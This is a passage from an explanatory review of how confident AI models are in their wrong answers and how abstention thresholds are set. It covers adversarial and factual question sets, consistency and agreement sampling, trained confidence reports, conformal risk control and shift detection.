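Disputed labels are a weaker objection to AdVQA, because people agreed with one another more on its questions than on the ordinary ones. The rest of the objection is partly right. Accuracy fell by 63 percentage points for the model that workers questioned and by 45 for the retrained copy, so roughly 70% of the drop carried over to a model that was not used to collect the questions. That share may be an underestimate, because Sheng and colleagues used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of each of the other models.

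BLIP came out a year later and had no part in the collection either, so the way AdVQA was collected did not guarantee BLIP's 43% accuracy or its many confident mistakes there. Khan and Fu used BLIP's official version, tuned on VQAv2 and on Visual Genome, another set of questions about photographs. MoViE+MCAN probably makes some of the same mistakes, since both models learned from much the same questions and may miss the same distinctions.

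Models can also be overconfident on hard questions that weren't chosen using a model's mistakes. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables give the true chance, so the difficulty doesn't depend on how any model performs. On the hardest version, the models' average stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance was about 10%.

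Michael and colleagues attribute this pattern to regression to the mean. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it falls by less than accuracy does when questions get harder. The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, whose confidence averaged 53.5% over all the versions, against a true chance of 54.2%. For ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%.

AdVQA exposes real weaknesses that many models share, but its error rate is not an estimate of what ordinary users would see. Even when people tried to fool the model, fewer than four in ten of their questions did.

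### Confident errors on facts the model can recall

A model could make a confident error because it has learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude this case by studying mistakes on questions that a model could answer correctly. They tested small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

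A model counted as knowing an answer if it gave it six times out of six, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times with random sampling. The researchers then asked the question again after a different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. When the answer was now wrong, they measured the model's certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token
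- the gap between that probability and the runner-up's
- semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups.

In between 10% and 40% of the errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold for high certainty. Post-training seemed to make the problem worse. In one test, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

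One of the introductions contained deliberate spelling mistakes and a story about a weak student, so it could have provoked errors. The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 plainer prompts and had people check that they sounded neutral. With a sample of these prompts, the three base models gave wrong answers to 4% to 11% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Across models, datasets and measures, 9% to 43% of such errors were made with high certainty.

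Multiplying the two rates gives a rough idea of how common these errors are. With confidence measured by first-token probability, the base Mistral model made confident errors on about 1% of the questions it knew in TriviaQA and about 4% of those it knew in Natural Questions. These rates may be acceptable to someone who tolerates 10% risk, but not 1%.

These errors recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, the overlap between Mistral's confident errors under two different prompts averaged 41%, compared with 14% for same-size random samples of its errors. Different models, however, tended to make these errors on different questions. When two models both knew the answers, the overlap between their errors was only 9% to 16%. Unlike AdVQA, a test set built from one model's errors of this kind would be much easier for another model.

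It is less certain that the models "knew" the answers. The knowledge test included three worked examples and the later prompts only one, which may explain some of the changed answers. To check, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions the models had failed all six times. The two kinds of error seem different, though most errors on known questions remained uncorrected.

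The share of errors that count as certain also depends on the threshold. Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised the total number of confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the earlier notation, this maximises $t-f$, the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong ones that do. The 9% to 43% figures are values of $f$. Any imperfect signal leaves some errors above such a threshold, so the important result is how large $f$ was.

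The figures would have been higher if the researchers had used the natural proportions of right and wrong answers. When 95% of answers are right, rejecting 1% of the right ones adds as many misclassified answers as accepting 19% of the wrong ones. The threshold that misclassifies the fewest answers is therefore lower, and more wrong answers exceed it. Simhi and colleagues found this in early tests and chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers as the stricter test of their claim.

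### Factual questions collected against GPT-4

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had people write each question while looking at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. At least one of the four answers had to be wrong, which is a looser filter than AdVQA's because the other three could be right. Models from 2024 consistently overstated their confidence on these questions. How often a model gave the same answer in 100 attempts was a better guide to its accuracy, and for o1-preview the two roughly matched.

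In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests on newer models, with 50 attempts per question. They grouped answers by meaning, picked the most common one in half of the attempts, and measured how often it appeared in the other half. This agreement rate estimates the top answer's probability. Using the same attempts for both steps would inflate the estimate, because an answer is often the most common partly by luck.

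| SimpleQA | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Wang and colleagues counted a missing or unreadable stated confidence as 100%, which may exaggerate the errors in that column. Agreement was better calibrated for every model except Claude, which often repeated the same wrong answer. Claude's agreement averaged 83.5% when measured on all 50 attempts.

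Claude's agreement fell short of 100% by 16.5 points on average. An answer with an agreement of 50% or less falls short by at least 50 points, so at most 33% of Claude's answers can have had an agreement that low. Since 52% of its answers were wrong, at least 19% were wrong even though Claude gave them in more than half of its attempts.

SimpleQA's collection method can't be the whole explanation. On PopQA, which was not filtered for questions that models get wrong, the calibration error of agreement was larger than on SimpleQA for GPT-5.4 (0.26), Claude (0.39) and Gemini (0.31), and slightly smaller for the other two models.

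Newer factual tests add further filters. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions, favouring those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. GPT-4o and two later Claude models scored significantly lower on the new set, as Phang and colleagues' results would suggest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later relative of Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not. FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps only questions that models find hard, though it starts from subjects that interest many users.

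Models that abstain on their own still make many mistakes on such questions. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 declined to commit to an answer on 64.5% of the questions, and 46% of the answers it did give were wrong. GPT-5 answered 95% of the questions, and the same share of its answers were wrong.

Results for stated confidence in other recent models are mixed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% in the easier of two conditions. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more and was better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that newer models weren't always better calibrated.

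High confidence can be reliable, though. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's calibration error was under one percentage point, and Claude Opus 4.5's was five points.

### What it costs to remove a confident error

Raising the threshold far enough to remove an error also removes every right answer with the same confidence or less. If a model is calibrated, the number of right answers lost for each error avoided at confidence $c$ is

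$$\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

In the example with 1,000 questions, abstaining at a confidence of 0.40 avoids 60 errors and loses 40 right answers, or 0.7 per error avoided. Abstaining at 0.70 as well avoids another 90 errors and loses another 210 right answers, or 2.3 per error. Avoiding the last 30 errors, at 0.95, would lose 570 right answers, or 19 per error. At 0.99, abstaining would lose 99 right answers per error. Even when the probabilities are accurate, then, avoiding an error means losing more right answers at higher confidence.

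On the filtered questions, the second model has a risk of 40% even at its highest confidence, so no threshold can reduce the risk further unless the model stops answering altogether.

Mixing the two kinds of question combines these problems. Suppose the second model gets the 180 filtered questions along with 1,000 new ones of the original kind. With a threshold of 0.9, it answers 630 questions and gets 42 wrong, a risk of 6.7%, compared with 5% without the filtered questions. Because of the 12 extra mistakes, a user who can accept no more than 5% must raise the threshold above 0.95 and lose all 588 right answers. Real confidences take many more values, so coverage doesn't usually disappear all at once, but it can still fall steeply, as it did for OFA-Large when a tenth of the questions came from AdVQA.

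## What other signals add when questions may be unfamiliar

A wrong answer can have the same high top-answer probability as a right one, so a system needs more information to tell them apart. People who see only a model's outputs can get some of this information by asking it further questions. Those who can retrain the model can train it to output a confidence estimate, and those with labelled questions can rescale the scores or choose the threshold more carefully.

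### Asking other questions with the same answer

Khan and Fu check an answer with a second, smaller model that works backwards. It takes a picture and an answer, and writes a question to match. They trained it on VQAv2 questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the main model the original question and record its answer.
2. Give the picture and that answer to the question generator, which writes a question that should have the same answer.
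3. Ask the main model the new question about the same picture.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to five times in their tests, and count how often the original answer comes back.

The method needs no probabilities. With five new questions, the main model runs six times. When BLIP answered "5" to a question about the number of roses in a vase, the generator wrote "how many roses are there?" Other generated questions were worse, such as "why are the people hungry?" for people eating a "big sandwich".

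Khan and Fu argue that imperfect rephrasings can still work because the new question only needs to have the same answer, not the same meaning. Absurd answers may be easy to catch. For example, given a picture of surfers and the answer "unicorns", the generator asked what animals were in the water. A model looking at the picture probably wouldn't reply "unicorns".

But the generator isn't given the original question, so the count measures how well the answer fits the picture, not the question. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and three balls, and the model answers "2" when asked how many balls there are. The generator may then ask how many dogs there are, and the model's correct "2" counts as support for its mistake. This could be a serious problem on AdVQA, where the answer to many questions is a number.

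### Counting the coverage correctly

On OK-VQA, BLIP's coverage at 20% risk is 25% for all answers and 44% for answers that stayed the same all five times. The 44% is a share of the consistent answers only. Khan and Fu list coverage for these answers as 95% at 40% risk and 100% at 45% risk, which would be impossible as a share of the whole dataset because only about 40% of answers were fully consistent. If BLIP had to be fully consistent, it could therefore answer only about 18% of all OK-VQA questions at 20% risk, compared with 25% using confidence alone.

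The other 60% of answers were spread roughly evenly over the five lower levels of consistency, which allows a similar estimate for looser requirements:

| Times the answer had to come back | Share of OK-VQA answers | Coverage at 20% risk, as listed | Coverage at 20% risk, all questions | Coverage at 40% risk, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100% | 25% | 25% | 61% |
| At least once | 88% | 30% | 26% | 65% |
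| At least three times | 64% | 37% | 24% | 54% |
| All five times | 40% | 44% | 18% | 38% |

Rejecting answers that never came back gains one to four percentage points. Stricter requirements lose coverage.

Consistency is also a weaker signal than confidence. On OK-VQA, 40% of answers were fully consistent, and 55% to 60% of those were right, compared with 70% of the most confident 40% and 48% of all answers. On AdVQA, about a sixth of answers were fully consistent, and only 45% to 50% of those were right, compared with about two-thirds of the most confident sixth. At 30% risk, requiring full consistency lowered BLIP's coverage from 9% to 4% within the fully consistent group, which is less than 1% of all AdVQA questions.

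Consistency contains some information that confidence lacks, since many low-confidence answers were highly consistent. A rule that accepts lower confidence when an answer is consistent might beat either signal alone, but Khan and Fu report only strict cut-offs. Their results support using consistency when the provider hides the probabilities, or as a reason to reject answers the model never repeats, but not as a replacement for confidence when the probabilities are available. Higher consistency also went with lower risk for BLIP-2, which is about 55 times the size of the question generator, so the generator can be much smaller than the model it is used to check.

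Another approach changes the picture instead of the question. *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* (Avestimehr, Aye and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the output probabilities change when the part of the picture relevant to the question is removed. If they barely change, the model probably wasn't using that part. With four models on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, this worked about as well as existing methods based on probabilities, even using only the first token. The method requires access to the output probabilities, and it may miss cases where the model uses the right part of the picture but misinterprets it.

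### Sampling the same question

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeated sampling on nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. Agreement among 100 samples per question separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.84 across maths and general-knowledge tasks. The geometric mean of the token probabilities reached 0.66, or 0.62 when computed over the final answer alone, and stated confidence reached 0.64.

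A likely reason is that token probabilities describe a single line of reasoning, while sampling covers many. But taking 100 samples requires generating 100 long responses per question, and fewer samples don't always beat token probabilities. In the financial study, agreement over five samples did worse on tweets than the probability of the name's tokens.

Zollo and colleagues' main proposal moves most of this cost out of everyday use. They take a set of unlabelled questions, generate two responses to each, and record only whether the answers agree. Let $S$ be the chance that a fresh response gives the same answer as the first one, and let $B$ be 1 if the second response does so and 0 otherwise. One pair says little about $S$ for that question, but $B$ equals $S$ on average. Among questions with the same score $U$, such as the same token probability,

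$$\mathbb{E}[B\mid U]=\mathbb{E}[S\mid U].$$

Pooling many questions shows how often answers with a given score recur. The method fits a rising step function from score to this agreement rate, then uses it to convert a single response's score into a confidence. In the tests, fitting the function took 800 responses to 400 questions, after which each new question needed one response. A second version first trains a simple predictor to estimate agreement from the model's internal state, then rescales the predictor's output with a step function fitted in the same way.

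The table gives the average calibration error when the 400 questions came from the same source as the test and when they came from a different source.

| Confidence score | Same source, all tasks | Different languages | Different maths set | Different general-knowledge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unadjusted | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, rescaled by agreement | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
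| Trained predictor, rescaled by agreement | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement over 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Unadjusted token probability did better than its rescaled version when the maths questions changed. On maths from the same source, rescaling had reduced the error from 0.102 to 0.045, but a step function fitted on one maths set gave an error of 0.140 on the other. The raw probability did better because it had no adjustment that could go out of date, not because it had improved. Agreement over 100 samples had no such adjustment either.

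These are results for calibration, and the paper's summary of the shift tests doesn't include AUROC. Rescaling token probability can't improve its ranking, because the step function never reverses the order of two scores. The average AUROC was 0.65 after rescaling. The trained predictor reached 0.69 with two responses per training question and 0.71 with five, far below the 0.84 from sampling every question.

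Agreement also has a limit that more samples can't remove. If $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the reported confidence, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\big| \le \big|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\big| + \big|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\big|.$$

The method keeps the first term on the right-hand side small, at least for questions from the same source. The second term, the gap between correctness and repeatability, was large on SimpleQA for Claude Opus 4.6, which often repeated the same wrong answers.

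### Asking a second model

A second model can catch mistakes that the first one repeats, provided it makes different ones. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions, and the system answers only when they agree. If their mistakes are independent and they give the same wrong answer on a quarter of the questions both get wrong, the system answers 51% of questions with a risk of about 4%. If instead both are wrong on 25% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 15% of all questions, the system answers 80%, but its risk is 19%.

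Whether a second model helps catch errors depends on the questions. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found on known facts overlapped little between models, so a second model should catch many of them. Models shared many more of their mistakes on AdVQA. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that cheap models that choose from listed options fail on the same items as the larger language models that would check them.

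A second model can also judge a response without answering the question. In one of Zollo and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 4B read each question and response, and a simple predictor used Gemma's internal state to estimate agreement. Its average AUROC was 0.705, almost the same as the 0.708 from the answering model's internal state. This method requires one short run of a small model per question and works when the answering model's internal state is unavailable. However, the shift results above come from the version that uses the answering model's state.

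### Training a model to report its confidence

A company that controls the weights can train the model to state a better confidence, which adds only a few tokens to each response. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The target for the first is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, and the target for the second is whether this particular answer is right. Each confidence $p$ earns a reward of $1-(p-t)^2$, where $t$ is its target, and the model also earns a reward for a right answer.

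All the calibration training used maths problems with numerical answers. The out-of-distribution tests were GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table gives results for the larger model's final confidence.

| | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training | 58% | 57% | 5% |
| Calibration error, before training | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
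| Calibration error, rewarded only for right answers | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Calibration error, two trained confidences | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| AUROC, before training | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| AUROC, rewarded only for right answers | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| AUROC, two trained confidences | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Training that rewarded only right answers made stated confidence almost useless for abstention. When confidence itself was trained, the benefit carried over from maths to quite different questions. But better calibration didn't always make confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On GPQA, the smaller model learned to state lower confidence, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.09. It got no better at recognising its mistakes, and its AUROC stayed at about 0.58.

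The second confidence also isn't clearly necessary for abstention. For the larger model, a simpler method had a slightly higher AUROC than the two-confidence method on all three sets. It trains only a confidence after the answer, using the success rate over several attempts as the target. The two-confidence method was better mainly in calibration. When Finlay and colleagues swapped its two targets, calibration error rose on every out-of-distribution set for both models. On the maths problems, the smaller model's error fell slightly after the swap, so testing it only on familiar questions would have made the worse design look better.

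SimpleQA remained too hard for either model. Starting from 5% accuracy, a filter would have to multiply the odds of a right answer by 76 to reach 80% accuracy, and an AUROC of 0.67 suggests it would fall far short.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

With labelled questions, a user can rescale confidence or choose a threshold by its measured risk. Rescaling helps under some shifts. In Saeed and colleagues' tests on classification and multiple-choice tasks, temperature scaling on familiar data reduced a fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average calibration error on shifted data from 0.126 to 0.087. The error on familiar data was 0.018.

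Conformal risk control uses counted mistakes instead of the probabilities. The user picks a tolerable risk and a chance of failure, which Salem and colleagues set at 10% and 5%. For each candidate threshold, the method counts how many labelled questions the system would answer and how many of those it would get wrong. It calculates the highest true risk still plausible given those counts, and keeps the loosest threshold for which this risk is at most 10%.

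If the system answers $n$ questions without a mistake, the upper bound $u$ satisfies

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05.$$

If the system makes no mistakes, $n$ must be at least 29 for $u$ to be 10% or less, and at least 299 for $u$ to be 1% or less. If it makes four mistakes in 100 answers, the bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes at the 10% limit.

The calculation assumes that the labelled questions and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Four mistakes in 100 answers are then evidence about the next answer, because any of those 100 questions could equally well have been the next one. This argument fails if the next question comes from a different source. Answers above the same threshold might be wrong 40% of the time on the new source, but the calculation would still give 9%, because it uses no data from that source.

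The guarantee can fail even without a shift. In Salem and colleagues' tests, risk exceeded the limit about twice as often as the 5% they had allowed for. They blame the small calibration set, but a valid bound should hold at any size. Part of the cause is probably that the method tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, which makes it more likely that a threshold that is too loose will pass by chance. Saeed and colleagues avoid this problem by testing thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure.

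### Carrying a guaranteed threshold to new questions

With thresholds calibrated on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC Challenge questions. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a larger shift in those two models' scores than in Llama-3.1-8B's. But they also report that models of this size are too weak on MMLU-Pro to answer a useful number of its questions at 10% risk. The two models may therefore have had hardly any usable threshold to transfer. If so, their zeros on ARC Challenge reflect the difficulty of MMLU-Pro more than the difference between the two datasets.

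In their other test, they set thresholds on Natural Questions and applied them to TriviaQA, and the system answered nothing. It also answered nothing when they calibrated on up to 500 labelled TriviaQA questions, which involves no transfer. The confidence score evidently couldn't meet the 10% limit on TriviaQA even under the conditions the guarantee requires.

New labels helped Llama a great deal on ARC Challenge:

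| Labelled ARC questions | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, ARC labels only | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Coverage, ARC and MMLU-Pro labels together | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

The formula gives zero for 25 labels because even 25 right answers out of 25 aren't enough. With 100 or more labels, adding the MMLU-Pro questions made the results worse, presumably because so many of them were difficult. The new labels also have to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen's coverage on ARC fell from 85% to 9%, because right answers marked wrong used up nearly all the permitted risk.

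Saeed and colleagues tested abstention thresholds without labels for the new questions. They calibrated the thresholds for a 10% risk on familiar tasks plus two other datasets, then applied them to nine kinds of shifted data, with three training runs per model. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the risk with a threshold on top-answer confidence exceeded 10% in 15 of the 27 tests and averaged 16.0%. With a learned score that also used the entropy, the margin and the number of options, the risk exceeded 10% in five tests and averaged 6.4%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the risk exceeded 10% in five tests with top-answer confidence and three with the learned score.

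The learned score hardly changed the ranking within each dataset. Saeed and colleagues think it helped because a top probability doesn't mean the same thing for a task with two options as for one with 77. A score that takes account of the number of options can partly correct for this difference. However, the learned score reduced the smaller model's coverage from 43% to 38%, and its advantage didn't hold for every model. For Phi-4-mini, which the researchers hadn't fine-tuned, top-answer confidence never went over the 10% limit.

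Adding a measure of how unfamiliar each input looked made the learned score worse. On its own, that measure predicted mistakes about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50 for the two Qwen models. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models made confident mistakes on some that looked familiar.

### Checking the stream before applying a threshold

Unfamiliarity is more useful for deciding whether an old threshold still applies to new questions. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 familiar items followed by 200 that came partly or entirely from a different source. One detector, CUSUM, adds up small departures from the usual values and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. When it tracked the distance between new inputs and familiar ones, it detected 97% to 98% of complete changes of subject, after about 12 items on average. When it tracked top-answer confidence,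 it detected nearly as many, after 6 items for the smaller model and 22 for the larger one. Confidence can therefore reveal a shift across many questions even when it is unreliable for any single one.

Both versions missed streams in which only the frequency of each answer changed. A test that compared each model's recent answers with their usual frequencies detected 95% and 99% of these streams for the two models, after about 36 items. It needs no labels or probabilities, so it works with black-box access, but it raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams. None of the shifted sources consisted of adversarial questions, which can look much like familiar ones.

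Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm isn't always enough. On MMLU, the models made many confident mistakes. With the original threshold, the smaller model's risk exceeded the 10% limit in 98% of streams after the questions changed. The switch lowered that share to 44%, but for the larger model the share fell only from 100% to 84%. On customer requests that often matched none of the listed options, the switch cut the smaller model's coverage from 14% to 5%, and the share of streams over the limit rose from 20% to 38%. After an alarm, it would be safer to stop answering automatically until someone has labelled some of the new questions. Llama's results on ARC suggest that 50 to 100 labels can be enough to start again, if the model is reasonably accurate on the labelled questions.
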